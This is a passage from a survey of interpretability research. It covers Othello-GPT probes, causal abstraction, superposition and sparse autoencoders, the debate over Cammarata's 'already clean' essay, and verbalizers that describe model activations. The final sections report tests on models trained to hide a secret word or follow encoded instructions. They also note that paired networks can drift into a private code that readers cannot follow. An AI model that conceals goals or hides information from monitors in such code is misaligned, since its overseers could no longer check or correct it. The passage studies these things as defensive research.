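### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model and changed only the probe's labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 75 per cent when the labels were colours.

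The opening above shows how the two sets of labels differ. Suppose White answers Black's C5 with E6, which traps the black disc on E5 and turns it white.

| Square | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |

The discs on D4 and E4 have not changed, but their owner labels have swapped because it is now the other player's turn. E5 has changed colour but is still labelled as the opponent's disc, because the turn has changed too.

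The owner labels suit the model's task because they make the rule for legal moves the same on every turn. From an empty square, a straight line must run through one or more "yours" discs to a "mine" disc. White could play E6 because a line ran from it through E5 (yours) to E4 (mine). Black can now play F4 because a line runs from it through E4 (yours) to D4 (mine). With colour labels, White and Black would need separate rules.

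The labels "mine" and "yours" also explain why the linear colour probe failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then m × p, where 1 means black and −1 means white, and a linear probe cannot compute this product from m and p. In the table, D4 is black in both columns, since (−1) × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, and E4 is white in both.

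A linear probe that reads m and p computes a score am + bp + k, which should be positive for black and negative for white. Over many games, every square goes through all four combinations of m and p, two of them black and two white. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2k because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores for the two white cases. A linear probe can't get all four cases right, because 2k would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can compute the product of m and p, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

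A probe that could only tell occupied squares from empty ones would have to guess the colour of the discs on the occupied 47 per cent of squares. It would get about half of these wrong, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent, so they had learned little about colour.

If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model has hardly any record of the board. The information was there in a very simple form, but their probes labelled the pieces black or white, as a spectator would. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe may therefore mean that the interpreter chose the wrong labels.

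It is unclear how accurately a linear probe predicts the new labels from an untrained model. Nanda and colleagues list an accuracy of 34 to 37 per cent, but always answering "empty" would do better than that, so these figures may be error rates. In either case, the probe on the trained model is far more accurate.

The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the desired state to the activation vector at every layer, much as Todorov and colleagues later did with face embeddings. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when changing a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when erasing a disc.

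These numbers don't show that "mine" is a better description than "black". On any single turn, making a black disc white is the same change as giving it to the other player, and intervening with the nonlinear colour probe worked almost as well. One fixed direction per square works whoever is to move, which favours the owner labels. The model's structure also supports them, because some of its attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, draw only on every second move, and therefore on only one player's moves.

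Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which feature the interpreter takes it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit holding the square of the distance between two objects. The unit represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

Later work depends less on the choice of probe labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the models had learned very similar board features.

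### Matching a network to an algorithm

Behind the Othello experiments is a hypothesis about an algorithm: the model turns the moves into a board and the board into legal moves. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition

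τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H the algorithm and i a change to the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

In a simplified version of their example, a small network receives two pairs of numbers, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), where each number is 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The hidden units for the first pair are h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0), and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. The proposed algorithm decides whether each pair is "same" or "different" and then compares the two results. For the first pair, the translation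 maps the hidden units to "same" if h₁ = h₂ and to "different" otherwise.

The input (1, 1, 0, 1) gives the hidden values (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer "no". For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0. Copying these two values into the first run changes its hidden values to (1, 0, 0, 1) and its answer to "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes", because changing its first verdict to "different" makes its two verdicts equal. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

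*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. Locating the variables requires each to have its own group of units, as in the small network. Trained networks seldom have such groups, because the information often lies along directions rather than in single units, as in the face networks. Researchers therefore pass the activation vector through a reversible function, called the alignment map, then swap values in its output and convert the result back. They usually train this map until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, groups of units did not correspond to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal the variables.

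### What an unrestricted map can find

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer, that some activation vector in each layer leads to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

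This is roughly because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from that vector, as in a lookup table. It can then assign each swap an activation vector that happens to produce the required answer. The network only has to be able to give that answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also matched algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a complex nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained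 model.

So an intervention needs an untrained baseline as much as a probe does. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be allowed to be, which they note was never settled. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They say the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network as each algorithm predicts. But most of these descriptions explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If a general ability to judge "same" and "different" explains this, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows.

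By this standard, researchers should restrict the map and defend the restriction by showing that the result holds for new cases. The complex maps failed such a test in one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, where accuracy was low on sentences containing names that had not occurred in training. Another reason to use linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily extract linear information, because their computations start with weighted sums. But linear maps can miss information. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear form.

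### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in the language model Pythia-1B for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear map that made the model appear to follow this rule.

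Two units are enough to show how this can happen. Unit g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the output. Unit n makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. All the subjects are singular, so n = −1. An interpreter now describes the state by two other numbers,

u = g  and  v = n − 1.5g

which is a reversible linear map. For "the man", u = −1 and v = 0.5. Replacing u with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and keeping v gives n = v + 1.5u = 2, so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb, but the only link between them is the 1.5 that the interpreter put into the map.

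The paper also gives a more plausible example. In 27 + 64, the units add to 11, so a 1 carries to the tens. The researchers found a linear map for Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to isolate this carry, because swapping its value changed the answer by ten. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, down from 99.1 per cent. Similar maps could use the same information to change the answer by amounts other than ten. The model may have compensated for the removal, as BERT did in its later layers, but the result suggests that it does not normally add this way.

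The Othello results are less open to this objection. In the carry experiment, training adjusted the map until the swaps gave the desired answers, so agreement with the algorithm was partly built in. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce legal moves, though researchers did tune a few settings of the intervention, such as the size of the change and the layers. The predicted moves could therefore have failed to fit the changed board, and the fact that they did fit supports the probes' reading.

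### One board or many local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. It has to compute the current board in fewer steps, and those steps may not resemble the rules of the game.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the model does not rely only on its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. They compared the first layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this became more common towards the end. The model may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, since an empty square is then more likely to be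 a legal move. But it still used the board, because changing a disc in its internal representation after move 30 had the expected effect, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the intervention.

Other researchers have looked for the local rules themselves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite a unit that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", the label for the opponent's discs. This rule can be wrong, because A4 may have trapped discs along another line and left that column unchanged.

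Singh and colleagues tried to describe each unit with a decision tree of at most four questions about the board and the latest move. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. The model's predictions remained accurate when the researchers replaced these well-described units with their trees, but became much worse when they removed the units.

They also tested individual rules. For each square, they selected the units whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a certain diagonal, and set those units to zero. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, and in 8 per cent when a different pattern did. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases something else in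 the model kept the move's probability above that level.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The interventions show that the model's predictions depend on a record of each square, and the local rules describe how the model produces and uses that record. The record contains the same information as a board, but the model may have no single procedure for tracing a line of discs that works everywhere on the board.

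A tree with four questions cannot represent a unit that responds only when five conditions hold at once, and it may also fail to represent one that responds gradually. Some of the 1,135 units that the trees described poorly may therefore follow rules that this method could not express. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits, reported by Maar in 2025, that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not work by such rules.

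## The image neuron that responded to cats and cars

Singh and colleagues could describe Othello-GPT's units with rules because the squares of the board and the latest move give a short list of things a unit might respond to. Photographs have no such list, so researchers who study image networks have to look at the pictures that excite a unit, usually called a neuron, and guess what they have in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, seemed to respond to cats and to the fronts of cars. It became the standard evidence that networks pack unrelated things into one unit. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread it.

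### How researchers label a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out the ones that give the neuron its highest values. If they all show dogs' snouts, the researcher calls it a snout neuron. The collection limits what the researcher can find. If none of the photographs shows a fire, the researcher won't notice that a neuron responds to flames. A photograph also shows many things at once, so the neuron may be responding to the fur or the grass rather than the snout.

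Feature visualization avoids the collection by making a picture from scratch. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes every dot in the direction that raises the neuron's value:

x′ = x + α ∂h/∂x

Here x is the picture, h is the neuron's value and α is the step size. For example, an invented neuron might compute h = a − b + c − d from the brightness of four dots in a row. For a uniform grey picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), h is 0. A step of 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and h = 0.4. After five steps the picture is striped, (1, 0, 1, 0), and h can't rise any further. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board in much the same way, but they changed an activation vector instead of the input.

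For a neuron deep in a network, the derivative depends on the picture, so the procedure can produce different pictures from different starting points. 高 (2026), in the Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, recounts that the first synthesised pictures, from 2009, were psychedelic patterns. Later pictures became clearer when researchers required them to keep exciting the neuron after small changes, such as a shift to one side. With each such requirement, the interpreter adds an assumption about what the neuron's preferred picture should look like.

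Long before these methods, Robinson (1992) doubted in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* that researchers could learn much from single hidden units. In simple networks modelled on the brain's control of eye movements, the hidden units contained only "bits and scraps of signals", and Robinson suggested that units become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. Engineers would see no point in examining such units one by one, yet neurophysiologists spend their careers doing this with real neurons. NETtalk and EMPATH fit Robinson's view, since researchers also learned little from their single units.

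InceptionV1 seemed to fit it too. The neurons in its early layers were fairly easy to understand, but according to 高, researchers thought people could understand only about 5 per cent of those in the last layer.

### More features than units

The neuron is 4e:55, number 55 in a layer called 4e. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older interpretation, that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no underlying feature as far as anyone can tell. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated meanings. In the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues added a second case from the same network, where a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs.

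The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where x is the activation vector, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ says how strongly the feature is present. There are many more features than units, but for any one input nearly all the aⱼ are zero.

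For example, suppose a layer has two linear units and has to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a flower. It can represent them as three directions 120 degrees apart: cat (0.5, 0.87), car (0.5, −0.87) and flower (−1, 0). A later unit can detect a feature by multiplying each number in the activation vector by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding up the results.

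| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat score | Car score | Flower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later unit turns negative scores into zero, it identifies any single feature perfectly. When two features are present, the right features still get positive scores, but the scores are too low. When all three are present, the layer's output is the same as for a picture with none of them. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 5 per cent of pictures, about 95 per cent of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one.

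Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, although the two can always be told apart from the layer as a whole. In the face networks, a rotation could give glasses and a beard a unit each. No rotation can give cats, cars and flowers a unit each here, because two dimensions contain only two directions at right angles. The pairing of cats with cars is arbitrary, since rotating all three directions by 120 degrees makes unit 1 respond to cars and flowers instead, and the layer works just as well. If real networks are like this, finding what a neuron's most activating pictures have in common tells us almost nothing about what the network has learned.

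### Sparse autoencoders and who names their items

On this view, researchers have to find the directions before they can label anything. For this they use the sparse autoencoder, the tool that Aparin and colleagues applied to Whisper and Todorov and colleagues to face embeddings. It computes a list of numbers z from an activation vector x, then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ plus a constant, where dⱼ is the direction that it has learned for item j. The list is typically 16 to 64 times as long as the activation vector. Training minimises the average of

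L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the values in the list, and λ sets its weight. Many newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many items can be active.

In the toy layer, the state for "cat" is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the cat direction can rebuild this state with one item of strength 1, for a penalty of λ. An autoencoder that has learned only the directions of the two units must use 0.5 of the first and 0.87 of the second, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The same holds for "car", and the penalty for "flower" is λ either way, so the total penalty is lower with the three feature directions than with the two unit directions. This method works only if every direction has a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making z smaller and the directions longer.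 The penalty also slightly weakens the reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for the cat item is 0.95 instead of 1.

No term in L refers to cats, so after training the items are as unlabelled as the neurons were. Because there are tens of thousands of items, researchers usually have a language model name them. In one common procedure, the model first reads passages in which an item is active and writes a description. It then receives new passages with certain words marked, and uses the description to predict whether the item was active on those words. A high score means the description helps predict when the item is active. It doesn't show that the network uses the item or learned it.

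### Readable items from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the baseline that was missing for NETtalk and for Elman's network. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each autoencoder processed 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and had a list 64 times as long as the activation vector, with 32 items active at a time. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

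- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- a control in which a word received a new random vector every time it occurred

For each autoencoder, a language model described and scored 100 randomly chosen items. Across model sizes and layers, the three versions with random weights had scores close to the trained model's and far from the control's. Standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as reconstruction error, were also broadly similar.

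Some of the descriptions show how much the labelling model contributed. In the largest model with all its weights randomised, one item was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. In the version that kept its word vectors, another item was active on "small", and the labelling model described it as "adjectives describing size".

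An untrained network can support such items because the same word always enters it as the same vector. Multiplying a sum of features by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = Σⱼ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

which is a sum with the same strengths and new directions. If the input is sparse in this way, the result is too. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear units may even make their input sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models. Kolen had found something similar in untrained recurrent networks.

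The average score therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, much as Thornton had argued about cluster analysis. But Heap and colleagues don't claim that the items from trained models are worthless, and their measurement of how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens suggests they aren't. In the random models, most items in every layer responded to one token or a few. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, and some items responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Training seems to have produced more abstract items, which the average score didn't reflect.

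Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version they fixed its directions at random values, in another they fixed the weights that decide when each item is active, and in a third they let the directions move only a little from a random start. These baselines did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on real language models.

| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
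|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match between items and their descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it comes from interventions. Editing a model through partly random items worked as well as editing it through learned ones, so a successful edit doesn't show that an item is one of the model's own features. However, the baseline whose directions could move a little still had a good deal of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it could also have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

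A second test suggests that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them. It used artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders reproduced 71 per cent of the variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

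### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

In an essay, Cammarata rejects the evidence that led researchers to autoencoders and interprets neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. According to 高, it responds to a fox's pointed face, flames, the tapering front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it.

One explanation for the older reading is the way feature visualization works. The procedure changes a picture to push a neuron's value as high as possible. Because InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, it tends to add whiskers and fur, even if the outline alone would activate the neuron, and people see an animal in the result. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure so that the synthesised picture activated the network along paths that real photographs also activate. They also searched for the pictures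 that suppress the neuron most, which the older studies had neglected.

InceptionV1 had the same weights in 2020 and 2026, so a given photograph of a cat produced the same value in neuron 4e:55. Only the interpretation changed, as when Nanda and colleagues relabelled Othello-GPT's discs "mine" and "yours". The new interpretation is better supported because it explains the neuron's responses to flames and water jets, which "cat or car" does not predict. It also has to explain the cat legs in the older description.

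"V shape" is still an interpreter's phrase, chosen partly because round shapes suppress the neuron. InceptionV1's neurons turn negative totals into zero, so later layers receive the same value from 4e:55 whether a ball suppresses it strongly or a blank wall leaves it just below zero. The network therefore can't use the neuron's output to detect roundness. Raising that output would show what it contributes. If later layers use it for V shapes in general, the change should also affect answers about pointed things other than cats and cars.

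Cammarata's team traced the signal and disabled parts of the circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car signal seemed to be spread across dog neurons. By 高's account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and they pass this on to later neurons for both cars and dogs. For the older interpretation to be right, some later neuron would have to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, as the scores in the toy layer do. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination" and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

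Another experiment tested what a network does when it has too few neurons. The team reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. The team reported that all ten were clearly interpretable and had simply become broader. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each preferred a different angle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Features can share neurons with little interference only if they seldom occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves and round shapes, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a layer of curve detectors to mix unrelated things.

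The essay reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in a version of InceptionV1 that Cammarata trained with later design improvements but the same size and data. When Cammarata retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy, although the neurons there seem to have expanded into neighbouring features rather than arbitrary mixtures. So the interpretation of 4e:55 changed while the network stayed the same, whereas the 99 per cent figure also depends on a different network.

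### Ninety per cent of the neurons in a language model

The essay extends the claim to language models. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a start-up that researches interpretability and has a commercial interest in it, calls the text an "informal research essay and working hypothesis". It reports preliminary audits of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and to another with negative ones counts as two poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

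In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, gives what seem to be the numbers behind this figure. In GPT-2, a short description captured more than half the variation in 5,203 of 307,000 neurons. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects a newer model and better tools, but also a different standard for interpretability. A neuron can have one main function and still vary a good deal in ways that a short description misses. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as "one thing".

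The second of these is the harder problem. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots like a tree. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is plausible when someone has watched the neuron during training. But a person who sees only the finished neuron can, by looking hard enough, find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a coherent story proves little unless it also predicts something.

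*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, applies that test to the descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

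These tests connect the descriptions to what the model does, which lists of examples that activate a neuron cannot do. Tigges and colleagues also looked at which parts of the network each neuron interacts with, and found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the texts used. Interpretability is supposed to warn of unexpected behaviour, so the descriptions should also hold for gibberish, for attempts to get round a model's safeguards and for patterns that the model meets for the first time in a prompt. The photographs raised the same difficulty, since a neuron's label can only be as good as the examples that someone thought to try.

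*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises further reactions gathered by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

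Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone who knows what each neuron responds to may still not be able to explain how thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how large these combinations are in 23 open models. It counted the neurons each model needed to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent, the rise Tigges and colleagues had found when they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen groups for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each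 token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a correct one-line description, an explanation of a single predicted token would start from 286,000 lines. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90 per cent figure itself, though inneratom-ai has announced a study that will.

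## Language models that describe a model's internal states

The AI agents that described Qwen's neurons worked from examples of text that activated each neuron. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives the activation vector itself and describes it in words. This saves a lot of work, because nobody has to choose a property in advance or compare thousands of examples. But the verbalizer is also a network with unlabelled internal states, and it has learned enough about the world to write a plausible description of almost anything.

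### Questions put to a copy of the model

The verbalizers that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained can answer any question in ordinary language. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, one for each activation vector. After the copy's second layer, the researchers add each vector v to the copy's own state h at the matching placeholder:

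h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). This scaling gives vectors from different layers a similar strength. The copy's remaining layers then process the placeholder as they would a word, and the copy writes an answer.

A copy without further training does this poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds.

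- The target has a conversation under hidden instructions, for instance to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions.
- The target processes a text from one of seven existing datasets, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The oracle receives the vectors for up to 20 tokens of a text and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

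The first two kinds need answers that someone has prepared. The third takes its answers from the text, so it can use any collection of documents.

An oracle could do all of this by working out what the target had read, so the main tests require information that the text does not contain. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle had been trained only on vectors from the original Gemma. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines internal states. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction without mentioning it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. Methods that only prompt the model, for instance to complete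 a sentence beginning "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

Karvonen and colleagues also took one vector from a model trained to give bad advice and one from the original model, both for the same harmless prompt, and gave oracles the difference. The oracles did about as well as a specialised method that needs around a hundred trial runs to set up. Both methods typically identified the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments, but did not detect that anything was wrong with the advice.

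Nearly four out of five answers about the secret word were wrong, and a reader can't tell them from the right ones by their wording. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

### Turning a vector into text and back

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples whose answers are already known. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbalizer without them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which never receives h, has to rebuild it from z. Training reduces the average of

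L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. A sparse autoencoder has a similar aim but rewrites the vector as a list of numbered items, which someone then has to name. Here the code is already in English.

Both models begin as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. It learns in the usual way, by comparing its output with h and adjusting its weights. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it produces words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several texts for the same h, and each text's score depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild h from it. Training then makes texts like the better-scoring ones more likely.

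The researchers measure success as the share of variation that the reconstruction captures, which is 1 minus the unexplained share that Shen and colleagues calculated for speech models. Always answering with the average activation vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders trained on three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

L does not require z to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving, since two networks can learn to pass information in a private code as easily as in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

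Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave both models some preliminary training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activation vector at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the list. This training alone captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. Claude saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what happens inside a model at that point. The researchers write that their instructions to Claude deliberately lead "the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the lists, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasted throughout the later training.

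Second, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how the penalty compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next word, p, with those it had after the warm start, q:

penalty = β Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

The sum runs over all possible words w, and β sets the penalty's weight. Suppose only two words are possible, and each had a probability of 0.5 after the warm start. If the probabilities are still 0.5 each, the penalty is zero. If they have moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is β(0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.37β. The verbalizer's wording can still change, but only where the change improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty.

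These measures seem to have prevented a private code. The reconstructions became only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. But the interpreter has now put in quite a lot, including the English language, Claude's idea of what matters in a text, and a penalty for moving too far from it.

### False claims that help the reconstruction

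In five tests where the researchers knew what a vector ought to contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. In one test, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the target model had processed, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

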